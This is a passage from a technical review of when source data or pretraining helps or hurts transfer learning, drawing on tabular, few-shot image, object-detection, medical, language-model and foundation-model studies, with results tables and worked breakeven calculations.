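*Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation* (Lin and Li, 2026) studies concept shift with TabPFN-2.5, a pretrained network for tabular data. The network takes labelled rows and new rows as input and predicts labels for the new rows without further training. It can take only a limited number of rows, so a large source dataset has to be cut down first.

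Each row in the simulations has ten features and a number to predict. There are 150 labelled target rows and 20,000 source rows, of which the model can use 500 or 1,000. Under the linear shift, the weights of five features differ between source and target. Under the nonlinear shift, the difference includes a squared term, a sine wave and an interaction between two features.

The simplest transfer method picks source rows at random and has the model predict the target labels from them. It then has the model learn the remaining errors from the 150 target rows and adds this correction to the prediction. Lin and Li's method instead selects source rows that are close to the test rows and whose labels roughly agree with the predictions of a model trained only on the target data. It also averages the labels of nearby source rows to reduce noise and can fall back on the target-only model. The table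 shows squared errors with 1,000 source rows.

| Source | Target-only error | Error with random source rows | Error with selected source rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One population, linear shift | 0.592 | 0.196 | 0.176 |
| One population, nonlinear shift | 0.733 | 0.282 | 0.269 |
| Two populations, linear shift | 0.978 | 1.674 | 0.556 |

In the first two rows, even randomly chosen source data cut the error by more than half. One can work out from the simulation's design how much the correction contributed. Applying the exact source rule to the target without correction would give an average squared error of 0.56 under the linear shift and 0.41 under the nonlinear one. Under the linear shift, that is about as good as using the 150 target rows alone.

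After correction, the order reverses: the error is 0.196 for the linear shift and 0.282 for the nonlinear one. The linear shift is larger, but 150 rows are enough to learn most of it, while a sine wave is much harder to learn from so few. When a method corrects the source, the breakeven point depends on both the size and the complexity of the difference between the rules.

Lin and Li also varied the number of target rows from 100 to 500, with between half and five times as many source rows. Correcting the source prediction generally beat the target-only model for both shifts. But they tested only one size of each shift, so the experiment does not show how the breakeven point changes as the shift grows.

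The result changed when half of the source rows came from a second population with different inputs and a very different rule. Adding random source rows then raised the error by about 70%, and using 1,000 of them instead of 500 barely helped. The model that used them still did worse than the target-only model at 300 target rows. The harm also persisted when Lin and Li moved the second population's inputs closer to the target's. The model's source prediction probably mixed the two rules, which left an error too complicated to correct with the target rows.

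A mixed source did help in a classification version of the simulation. With 150 target labels, the target-only model got 26.5% of cases wrong, and adding 1,000 random source rows reduced this to 16.1%. The useful half of the source has the same best classifier as the target because the more likely class is the same for every input, although the target labels are noisier. The other half follows a different rule but lies far from the target inputs, so a flexible model can treat it separately.

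Lin and Li also found both outcomes in a health survey. They predicted diabetes in one age and sex group using 100 labelled people from that group and up to 1,000 from the other groups. Adding randomly chosen people from the other groups clearly helped for older men, but the model trained only on the target group did better for younger men and women.

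## How do a few more labels per class change the value of the source?

In the Office-31 experiments, Amazon's undamaged pictures went from helping to hurting when about three more labels per class were added. That result comes from one method and one small photo collection. Other researchers have varied the number of labels across targets that differ naturally from the source, such as satellite images and X-rays. Most of them measured a model's accuracy with the source, but few also measured it without the source.

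### From photographs to chest X-rays

*A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark with four targets that look less and less like everyday photographs: diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. The source was part of miniImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each test task had five classes, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. Each class had 5, 20 or 50 labelled images, and the scores are averages over 600 random tasks.

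One way to use the source was ordinary pretraining, followed by a linear probe or fine-tuning. Another was meta-learning, which divides the source images into many small tasks to train the network to learn from a few labels. Two of the meta-learning methods were MatchingNet, which classifies an image by its similarity to each labelled image, and ProtoNet, which averages the features of each class's labelled images and picks the class with the nearest average. The baseline was a linear classifier trained on top of a frozen network with random weights, which used no source data.

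| Target | Labels per class | Random network, frozen | MatchingNet | ProtoNet | Pretrained, linear probe | Pretrained, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 5 | 69.7% | 66.4% | 79.7% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Crops | 50 | 86.6% | 58.5% | 90.8% | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| Satellite | 5 | 58.0% | 64.5% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Satellite | 50 | 71.7% | 54.4% | 80.5% | 86.6% | 90.9% |
| Skin | 5 | 37.9% | 36.7% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 48.1% |
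| Skin | 50 | 50.9% | 54.6% | 52.0% | 57.3% | 66.5% |
| X-rays | 5 | 21.8% | 22.4% | 24.1% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| X-rays | 50 | 26.2% | 22.1% | 29.3% | 36.0% | 35.5% |

The random network beat MatchingNet in eight of the 12 combinations of target and label count. It also beat one other meta-learning method in four combinations and another in five, though some of these differences are within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on the same source photographs beat every meta-learning method in all 12 combinations.

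The photographs were therefore a useful source, and the losses came from how some methods used them. Guo and colleagues suggest that meta-learning adapts a network too closely to the kind of task in the source. MatchingNet's accuracy on satellite images also fell from 77.1% with 20 labels per class to 54.4% with 50, which points to a fault in the method or its training.

Comparing the linear probe with the random network is a fair way to measure the value of the source, because both train only a linear classifier on frozen features. The table gives the difference between them.

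| Target | Gain with 5 labels (points) | With 20 | With 50 | Share of errors removed with 5 labels | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crops | 17.8 | 11.0 | 10.1 | 59% | 75% |
| Satellite | 17.7 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 42% | 53% |
| Skin | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 9% | 13% |
| X-rays | 3.6 | 5.1 | 9.9 | 5% | 13% |

For X-rays, the gain from the source nearly tripled as labels were added. Very likely, a few features learned from photographs are useful for X-rays, but the classifier needs more than five examples per class to identify them. For crops, the gain in points shrank mainly because accuracy approached 100%. On all four targets, the source removed a larger share of the errors with 50 labels than with five.

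With five labels per class, the gain from the source is larger for targets more similar to ImageNet. With 50, the gain no longer follows that order, and X-rays gain almost as much as crops. Guo and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on similarity to ImageNet, but the four targets rank in the same order by accuracy with the random network, so the ranking also reflects task difficulty.

A breakeven point could still exist. A network with all its weights trained might improve much more with extra labels than a frozen random network, which cannot learn features from the target.

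### Later results on the same benchmark

Fine-tuning does not always beat a lighter form of adaptation. In Guo and colleagues' results, it beat the linear probe by 9.1 points on skin images with 50 labels per class, but did not beat it on X-rays. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) compares ordinary fine-tuning with a version that simulates fine-tuning during meta-learning. With 20 labels per class, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better on targets far from the source and slightly worse on closer ones. According to *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025), fine-tuning a few-shot model called FRN lowered its accuracy on the benchmark, probably because the model overfitted the few labels.

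Much recent work starts from a large pretrained network and uses no source data during adaptation. *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) and *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (2026) both do this with one or five labels per class. When such a network is available, the value of additional source data depends on whether it improves on the network alone.

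Karania and Maul (2026) test this directly in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*. Their baseline is ProtoNet on a frozen network pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, with no further training. The alternative adds a small network, trained on miniImageNet tasks, that adjusts the features of the labelled images and the new image together before ProtoNet's averaging step. They evaluated both versions on the same 1,500 tasks per target and trained the added network five times.

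| Target | Labels per class | Accuracy without the source | Change with the source (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1 | 93.3% | +0.21 |
| Birds | 5 | 97.9% | −0.09 |
| Satellite | 1 | 62.1% | +2.07 |
| Satellite | 5 | 82.8% | −0.72 |
| Skin | 1 | 28.4% | −0.22 |
| Skin | 5 | 38.9% | −0.54 |

With one label per class, the change had the same sign in all five training runs on each target. With five labels per class, the average change was negative on all three targets, but every confidence interval included zero. The benefit on satellite images had disappeared, but it is unclear whether the source had become harmful.

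The satellite results also show that a better baseline leaves a source fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. With one label per class, the added network corrected 6.2 errors per 100 images and spoiled 4.2 right answers. With five labels, it corrected 2.2 and spoiled 2.9. The baseline's error rate fell from 37.9% to 17.2% between the two settings. If the added network had corrected and spoiled the same proportions as with one label, that fall alone would have turned the gain of 2.1 points into a loss of 2.7.

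The experiment measures the value of training on source tasks more than the value of new images. MiniImageNet is part of ImageNet, so the frozen network had probably seen many of the source photographs already.

### A hundred labels per class without a baseline

Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi cover more label counts than the benchmark studies, from 0 to 100 per class. Their few-shot experiment took 648 runs and combined four pretrained networks with different forms of adaptation, including LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B4 were pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled images. The table gives accuracy averaged over three marine targets, with every class weighted equally.

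| Labels per class | DINOv2, linear probe | ResNet-50, linear probe | EfficientNet-B4, linear probe | CLIP, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 12% | 31% |
| 1 | 46% | 35% | 45% | 22% |
| 5 | 68% | 62% | 61% | 42% |
| 10 | 73% | 71% | 69% | 50% |
| 20 | 79% | 76% | 75% | 55% |
| 50 | 84% | 83% | 84% | 62% |
| 100 | 85% | 84% | 85% | 71% |

DINOv2's lead over ResNet-50 falls from 11 points with one label per class to one point with 100. But its lead over EfficientNet-B4, which like ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, grows from one point with one label per class to seven with five. These comparisons therefore don't show that a larger pretraining collection matters most when labels are scarcest.

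CLIP with LoRA does worse with one label per class than with none. With no labels, CLIP classifies images using the class names, which worked fairly well on common sea animals (58%) but poorly on corals (15%) and on species from a Danish fjord (21%). With labels, the researchers trained a new classifier instead, so the drop comes from replacing what CLIP had learned about the class names with a classifier fitted to one picture per class. The new classifier needed five labels per class to do better than CLIP with no labels.

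Extra labels bring diminishing returns. Going from one to ten labels per class adds 27 points to DINOv2's accuracy, while going from 50 to 100 adds one point. But every run included the reef images, so the curves don't show whether those images raised accuracy by five points at every label count or lowered it by five. Their effect on a linear probe may well have been small.

The test also covered fewer classes as labels were added, because a class dropped out of the score once all its images were in the training set. Three of the nine coral classes had dropped out by 20 labels per class, and six of the 20 sea-animal classes had by 50. The remaining classes were the more common ones, so some of the improvement at high label counts may come from an easier test.

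### Curves that include a baseline

An older paper, *Learning What and Where to Transfer* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2019), does compare each model with training from scratch. The target was CIFAR-10, with 50 to 1,000 labels per class, and the source was a network trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The target network was trained both to predict its labels and to match the source network's features, while small auxiliary networks selected which features to match and in which layers.

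With 50 labels per class, this method reached 64.9% accuracy, about 25 points higher than training from scratch (40.0%). Its advantage was largest when labels were scarcest. A simpler method, in which the target network also learns to reproduce the source network's predictions, gained only about three points from the same source, reaching 43.3%. It needed 250 labels per class to match the first method's accuracy with 50.

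Jang and colleagues also tested two other targets with 500 labels per class. Their method improved on training from scratch by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100 and by 13.1 points on STL-10, another collection of photographs. One of the older transfer methods brought no gain on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and STL-10 has ten, so the totals were 50,000 and 5,000 labelled images. A network learns general features, such as edges and textures, from all the classes together, so labels per class are an incomplete measure of scarcity when training updates all its weights.

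*Bridging the Data Gap* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a study of image generation, includes both a target-only baseline and a deliberately wrong source. The task was to generate blurred, noisy or low-contrast pictures of a CIFAR-100 class, given plenty of clean pictures of that class and 1, 5 or 20 altered ones. The paper's method summarises the clean pictures as 16 numbers, changes those numbers in a way learned from other classes, and generates pictures from the result. It uses none of the altered pictures of the new class. The scores measure the distance between the distributions of generated and real pictures, so lower is better.

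| Altered pictures available | Clean source, no altered pictures | Target-only adaptation | Full fine-tuning on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.209 | 0.265 |
| 5 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.221 |
| 20 | 0.184 | 0.180 | 0.148 |

With one altered picture, using the source beats target-only adaptation by 0.031 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.047). With five or 20, the interval includes zero. The averages cross between five and 20 pictures, but the true breakeven point could be anywhere from just above one picture to beyond 20.

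With 20 pictures, full fine-tuning does better than the source, but Jiang and colleagues had chosen separate training settings for each number of pictures. When they used the same learning rate and 100 training steps throughout, the difference at 20 pictures was too uncertain to tell which did better. Better tuning of the baseline can therefore move the breakeven point even if the source and labels stay the same.

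In a separate test without altered pictures, replacing the clean pictures with clean pictures from another class raised the distance from 0.206 to 0.239. The benefit therefore depended on having the right source, not only on knowing how blur or noise changes a picture. But a classifier assigned only 2 to 3% of the generated pictures to the requested class, compared with about 50% of real ones. A source can bring the overall distribution closer to the target even when most of the generated pictures are useless as examples of their class.

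### Sampling noise at small label counts

With one label per class, a lot depends on which picture gets the label. Karania and Maul measured how far the average of a class's labelled images lay from the average of its 15 test images. If sampling noise were the only cause, going from one to five labels should multiply this distance by

√[(1/5 + 1/15)/(1 + 1/15)] = 0.5.

The measured ratio was 0.50 on all three targets. This kind of noise affects the models with and without the source, and subtracting their scores cancels only part of it.

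Suppose the negative transfer gap has a standard deviation of five percentage points across random sets of labelled examples. With five such sets, the 95% interval around the average gap is about ±6 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 100 sets.

Few-shot studies often average over hundreds of tasks, but the tasks may reuse the same images. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, point out that the usual confidence intervals then show how much results would vary across new tasks drawn from the same images, not across new images. One of their datasets has 840 texture images, so drawing 600 tasks of 100 images uses each image about 71 times. For one method, this gave an interval of ±0.5 points. When no image could appear twice, the interval was ±4.5 points, partly because the dataset had only enough images for eight tasks.

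Testing both models on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. In an example from Lafargue and colleagues, two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.675 across tasks. If the two sets of scores have equal variance, pairing them cuts the number of tasks needed for a given precision to about a third. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* keeps even more things the same across the two conditions it compares, including the initial weights of the adapted layers and the order of the training examples.

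### How to measure a breakeven point in labels

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured breakeven in a way that is useful here, although they compared two kinds of language model rather than training with and without a source. They increased the number of labels from ten to the full dataset, repeated each experiment 20 to 100 times, and reported two breakeven points at which a small fine-tuned model overtakes a large general one. At the lower number of labels, the small model is better on average. At the higher number, its average minus one standard deviation exceeds the large model's average plus one standard deviation.

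Accounting for variation in results raised the required number of labels by 100 to 200% on average. When the task was sorting news articles into four topics and the large model had labelled examples in its prompt, the number rose from 300 to 800. These counts are out of date because general models have improved a great deal since 2024, but the distinction between them is still useful. The lower count estimates where the expected gap between the models is zero, while the higher one is safer for someone with a single set of labels. Even at the higher count, the small model has about an 8% chance of scoring below the large one in a single comparison, if both models' results are independent and normally distributed with equal variance.

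Measuring a source's breakeven point requires training with and without the source at every label count, starting from the same pretrained network. Both runs should use the same labelled examples and put equal effort into choosing training settings. Any target labels used to choose those settings should count towards the label total. A further run with an irrelevant source of the same size can show whether the benefit comes from the source's content or from extra training.

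The test images and classes should stay the same at every label count, which was not the case in the marine experiment. Building each larger training set by adding to a smaller one also helps, because the curve then reflects the extra labels rather than a new sample. The label counts have to extend past the point where the gap changes sign, with several close together around it. Counts of 1, 5 and 20 are too far apart.

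The breakeven point also needs an uncertainty interval. Near the crossing, its uncertainty is roughly the uncertainty in the gap divided by how much the gap changes with each added label per class. If the gap is known to within one point and changes by 0.2 points per label, the breakeven point is uncertain by about plus or minus five labels per class. If the gap flattens out at zero, as in Newell and Deng's experiments without a shift, there is no crossing, and more repetitions will only show that the source has become unnecessary.

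## When does training from scratch catch up with a pretrained network?

Most few-shot studies stop at 50 or 100 labels per class and include no network trained from scratch, so they cannot show when pretraining stops being useful. Studies with larger target datasets can show this. Their source data is usually the pretraining data, so the target-only baseline is a network trained from scratch.

### Detecting objects in photographs

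An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. In 2018, researchers usually built one by starting from ImageNet weights. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether this was necessary by training the same detector from ImageNet weights and from random weights. They used COCO, a collection of 118,000 labelled photographs with 80 kinds of object and about seven labelled objects per picture. They scored both detectors by average precision (AP), which here runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the detector finds more objects, places the boxes more accurately and raises fewer false alarms.

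The benefit of pretraining depended on training length. After 180,000 steps, a common length for fine-tuning, the detector trained from scratch scored 36.8 and the pretrained one 40.3. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.3 and 41.1. A comparison at 180,000 steps alone would have shown a 3.5-point advantage for pretraining that disappears with longer training.

He and colleagues then reduced the number of COCO images. They trained both detectors with settings that suited the pretrained one, which put training from scratch at a disadvantage.

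| COCO training images | AP from scratch | AP with ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Training from scratch catches up with a pretrained network at between 3,500 and 10,000 images. With 1,000 images, choosing settings specifically for training from scratch raised its score from 3.5 to 5.4, still far below the pretrained network's score.

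On PASCAL VOC, another set of photographs, training from scratch did not catch up even with 15,000 images, scoring 77.6 against 82.7 with pretraining. VOC images average only 2.3 labelled objects each, in 20 classes. The total number of labelled objects can explain the difference from COCO, since a network learns its general features from all the classes together. VOC has about 35,000, which falls between the 25,000 in 3,500 COCO images and the 70,000 in 10,000. The number per class cannot explain it, because VOC has about 1,700, compared with about 900 for 10,000 COCO images.

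### From a tie to a loss

In the COCO results, pretraining became unnecessary but did little or no harm. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2020) used a different detector on the same dataset and found a clear loss from pretraining when data augmentation was strong. The augmentation ranged from simple flips and crops to heavy resizing and recolouring. With all the COCO labels, ImageNet weights raised AP by 0.3 under the weakest augmentation but lowered it by 1.0 under the strongest. Stronger augmentation lets a detector learn more from the same labels, and the detector trained from scratch benefited more than the pretrained one.

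Zoph and colleagues then kept the strongest augmentation and varied the share of COCO labels they used. They also tried stronger ImageNet weights, from a network that had learned from 300 million extra unlabelled images.

| Share of COCO labels | From scratch | ImageNet weights | Stronger ImageNet weights | From scratch, with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.7 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 34.1 |
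| 50% | 39.6 | 38.8 | 39.9 | 41.4 |
| 100% | 44.3 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 45.6 |

By linear interpolation, the breakeven point is about 43% of the labels (51,000 images) for the ordinary weights and 69% (81,000 images) for the stronger ones. These figures are rough, especially the second, which is based on differences of half a point or less. Both are much higher than the 3,500 to 10,000 images at which the earlier detector caught up, but the two studies used different networks and training settings, which can move the breakeven point.

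The last column shows that the ImageNet pictures were still useful. In self-training, a detector trained on COCO labels the objects in the ImageNet pictures, and a second detector then learns from both sets. The ImageNet labels now follow the target's rule, as far as the first detector has learned it. Self-training improved AP at every label count, including those where starting from ImageNet weights lowered it.

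### Fine-grained classes and medical images

For image classification, fine-tuning kept a small lead for longer. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) compares 16 networks on 12 datasets. Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations, but with the best network the lead was only 0.6 percentage points on a dataset of car models (93.3% against 92.7%) and 0.2 points on one of aircraft models (89.0% against 88.8%). On aircraft, training from scratch already matched fine-tuning with 16 labels per class, or 1,600 images. Fine-tuning was still faster. Averaged across datasets, it came close to its best accuracy after 26 passes through the training data, while training from scratch needed 444.

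Medical images differ more from ImageNet's photographs. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect an eye disease in about 200,000 photographs of the retina. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the AUC of ResNet-50 from 96.4% to 96.7% and made almost no difference to a family of smaller networks. On a chest X-ray dataset of similar size, ImageNet weights improved detection of some conditions and worsened it for others, mostly by no more than the variation between runs.

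Raghu and colleagues also repeated the retina test with only 5,000 images:

| Network | Parameters | AUC from scratch | AUC with ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Smaller network, version T | 8.5 million | 93.6% | 93.9% |
| Smaller network, version W | 8.4 million | 93.6% | 93.7% |

Pretraining on ImageNet raised ResNet-50's score by 2.4 points. But a smaller network trained from scratch would have recovered 1.4 of those points, so the practical benefit of pretraining was about one point. Comparing the same network with and without pretraining can therefore overstate how much a practitioner would lose by training from scratch.

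The X-ray result conflicts with Krones, who found that ImageNet weights raised AUC by 0.13 with about 75,000 labelled X-rays. The two studies used different X-ray collections and training procedures. Stopping training from scratch too early can also produce a large gap like this, as it did for the COCO detector at 180,000 steps.

### Measuring pretraining in units of target data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much target data pretraining replaces. They pretrained language models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. Suppose a model fine-tuned on D_F characters of Python reaches a certain loss, which measures how badly it predicts new code. A model of the same size trained from scratch would need some larger number of characters, D_E, to reach the same loss. The effective data transferred is the difference,

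D_T = D_E − D_F.

Dividing D_T by D_F gives the utility that Newell and Deng measured for images. The breakeven point is where D_T equals zero.

When target data were scarce, the results followed a simple formula,

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β,

where N is the number of parameters in the model, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary and word positions. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the constants for two sources:

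| Source | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half English text, half code in other programming languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

Take a model with 40 million parameters, pretrained on English and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. Then D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so

D_T = 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

The formula predicts that pretraining this model is equivalent to about 475 times the Python data used for fine-tuning. The measured value was closer to 1,000 times, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two even though it fits the trend well.

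With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by half, to about 215 million characters, but falls to 72 times D_F. Pretraining replaces more Python in total, but less relative to the Python available for fine-tuning. Ten times as many parameters multiply D_T by 2.4, so larger models also benefit more.

The formula gives no breakeven point, because D_T is positive for any amount of target data. Hernandez and colleagues fitted it only where the model had at most a tenth of the Python data it would need to get within about 1% of its best possible loss, and it no longer fits well with more data than that. With plenty of Python data, the smallest models, with about a million parameters, did worse after pretraining than when trained from scratch, and they remained worse even with 10 or 100 times the data needed to get close to the best loss.

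D_T is also hardest to measure near zero. When data is plentiful, adding more barely changes the loss, so a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the equivalent number of characters. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) avoids converting loss to characters by modelling the loss directly as a function of pretraining steps and fine-tuning examples.

### Why pretrained weights can hold a network back

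With unlimited target data and perfect training, the starting weights would make no difference. In the deep linear network, the source stops mattering once there are more target examples than features. But an ordinary network can reach many solutions, and training tends to find one near its starting point. If pretraining has tuned the hidden layers to English, fine-tuning may adapt those features to Python when other features would work better. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. A small network has few parameters available for new features, which may be why they found that pretraining hurt only small models.

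Some evidence suggests that networks stay close to their starting weights. Raghu and colleagues compared the layers of ResNet-50 before and after training on retina images and found that the lowest layers had changed little, even when they began with random weights. Smaller networks changed much more.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models with about a billion parameters each at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At the same loss on the fine-tuning data, models trained with smaller steps kept internal features closer to the pretrained ones. This protects old skills, but it could also preserve features that hurt performance on a very different target.

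Some of the harm may therefore come from poor settings. Hernandez and colleagues took most of their settings from work on training language models from scratch, did little to adjust them for fine-tuning, and say that better tuning might have removed the harm. Zoph and colleagues trained each detector until more training stopped helping, so stopping too early, at least, does not explain their result.

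### Frozen features fall behind first

A linear probe cannot change its pretrained features, so it should lose to training from scratch sooner than fine-tuning does. In *Deep Transfer Learning for Classification of Variable Sources*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2021) tested both methods on stars and other objects whose brightness changes over time. The input was 16 numbers summarising how each object's brightness varies, such as its period. They pretrained a small network on 144,823 objects from two sky surveys and adapted it to three others. The scores run from 0 to 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

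| Target survey | Training objects | From scratch | Fine-tuned | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hipparcos | 785 | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.823 |
| ASAS-SN | 231,000 | 0.874 | 0.871 | 0.838 |

The ranking of the methods reverses between the small target survey and the large one. These two surveys differ in more than size, but the third, ASAS, shows a similar pattern as its own training set grows. With about 260 to 1,300 training stars, or 29 to 144 per class on average, the linear probe did 3 to 7% better than training from scratch, but with more stars it did worse. Fine-tuning overtook the probe at around 1,700 stars and was about level with training from scratch by 4,300.

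On ASAS-SN, fine-tuning did slightly worse than training from scratch, by 0.003. Kim and colleagues treat the two as equal, although the difference is about two and a half times its standard error. The probe fell short by more than ten times as much. In the solvable models, too, frozen features leave an error that more labels cannot remove.

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* shows the same change on photographs. With 47 to 800 training images in total, a linear classifier on frozen features matched or beat fine-tuning. On the full datasets, fine-tuning won in 179 of 192 combinations.

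In other cases, neither form of transfer does worse than training from scratch, at least within the available data. In *Transfer learning from first-principles calculations to experiments with chemistry-informed domain transformation*, Yahagi, Obuchi and colleagues (2025) predicted the activation energy of catalysts, the energy barrier a reaction has to overcome. They had measurements for 141 catalysts and about a million simulated values of a related quantity, the energy with which a molecule binds to a surface. They used 10 to 13 of the measured catalysts to fit a straight line that converts the simulated quantity into activation energy. They then pretrained a network on the converted values and adapted it to the remaining measurements.

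The fine-tuned network and one with only its final layer retrained had almost equal errors, and both beat the network trained from scratch at every number of measurements. With the best source, the final error was 0.021 electronvolts, about a tenth of the error of the network trained from scratch.

The network trained from scratch was a very weak baseline, though. The measured energies have a standard deviation of only 0.036 electronvolts, so always predicting the average would give an error of about that size, and the network did much worse. The experiment shows that the simulations contain useful information, but a simpler model might have made much better use of 100 measurements. Yahagi and colleagues also tried simulated data for 11 other molecules, and the largest final error was 0.038 electronvolts, which is no better than predicting the average.

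### Foundation models against small specialised networks

A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared such models with small ones trained only on the target data. For DNA and satellite images, they started with standard convolutional networks and automatically searched for better filter sizes, filter spacings and training settings. For time series, such as electricity consumption, they used linear autoregression, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. Their largest autoregressive model had 513 parameters.

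| Field | Measure | Best foundation model | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 18 tasks | Average score, higher is better | 0.725 | 0.761 |
| Satellite images, 9 tasks | Average score, higher is better | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Time series, 28 tasks | Average error, lower is better | 0.538 | 0.551 |

With all the target data, the small models beat the foundation models on DNA and came close to them in the other two fields. Xu and colleagues then gave every model only 20% of that data. Two of the leading foundation models for DNA beat the small model, so the breakeven point for those two lies somewhere between 20% and 100% of the data. In each of the other fields, one foundation model beat the small model at 20%.

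These results do not measure the negative transfer gap, because the compared networks have different designs. On DNA, the search raised one standard network's score from 0.694 to 0.761, and pretraining the improved network might have raised it further. A fifth of a benchmark dataset can also contain far more than a few labels per class. The scores date from 2024, and newer foundation models may do better.

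Results since then vary by field. *Physics-informed Temporal Alignment for Auto-regressive PDE Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuned networks generally did worse on unfamiliar physical systems than networks trained from scratch, while Krones's 2026 results on chest X-rays strongly favour pretraining.

### Can pretraining go on for too long?

More pretraining usually gives a better model to start from, but it may also make the model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, from different points in its pretraining and trained each copy to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) did up to 3% worse at following instructions than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on science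 questions, although it had been the better model before fine-tuning. A model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues studied the cause in smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models that had trained for longer lost more of what they had learned. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. More pretraining helps early on, when the model improves faster than it becomes fragile. Later, the fragility can grow faster than the model improves, and this happens sooner with larger fine-tuning steps.

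Rofin and colleagues trace the fragility to the way developers reduce the learning rate during pretraining. Smaller steps let the model settle where the loss rises steeply if the weights change, so later training does more damage. Their fine-tuning experiments measured how much general skill the models lost and how well they fitted the fine-tuning data, but not their accuracy on new target examples.

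This fragility can coexist with the seemingly opposite problem of ossification, in which the weights change too little, because the two arise in different situations. Ossification appeared in small models with plenty of target data, where the old features hindered learning. Overtraining harms models when the new task still depends on their old skills. For example, a model cannot follow an instruction well if fine-tuning has damaged its general command of language.

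Neither study of overtraining included a model trained from scratch, which would probably perform very poorly on such small fine-tuning sets. Their results therefore address how much pretraining is best, but not whether to pretrain at all.

### Can a broad source make up for not being a close one?

With few labels, random weights are a very weak baseline, and broad pretraining rarely does worse. It did better with 1,000 and 3,500 COCO images, with 20% of the COCO labels, and with 5,000 retina photographs. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* found substantial gains on every dataset when labels were scarce. In tests by Guo and colleagues, features learned from photographs beat random features at 5, 20 and 50 labels per class, even on X-rays.

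A broader source can also stay useful up to a larger number of labels. With 20% of the COCO labels, weights pretrained with 300 million extra images helped twice as much as those pretrained without them, and they seemed to break even later. But they still lowered AP with all the labels.

Results from the DNA models suggest that variety in the training data can matter more than quantity. Xu and colleagues list two models with 500 million parameters each. The one trained on 20.5 trillion DNA letters from human genomes scored 0.625, while the one trained on less than a hundredth as many letters from many species scored 0.700. Human genomes are nearly identical, so most of the extra letters were probably repetition.

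Pretraining on data closer to the target still helps. For the model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the transfer formula gives 142 million characters of effective data after pretraining on English and almost four times as much, 545 million, after pretraining on the mixture of English and other programming languages. The advantage was smaller on satellite images. A network pretrained on 14 million ordinary pictures averaged 76.7, while those pretrained on satellite images averaged between 77.0 and 78.8.

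A source can also be broad and look similar to the target but lack the distinctions the target needs. ImageNet has 12,455 training pictures of cars, more than the 8,144 in the car dataset, but sorts them into only ten broad types, such as sports cars. The car dataset has 196 classes, divided by make, model and year. This is probably why pretraining added only 0.6 points there. It helped more with cats and dogs, where most of the target's breeds already have their own classes in ImageNet.

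## Can you tell beforehand whether a source will hurt?

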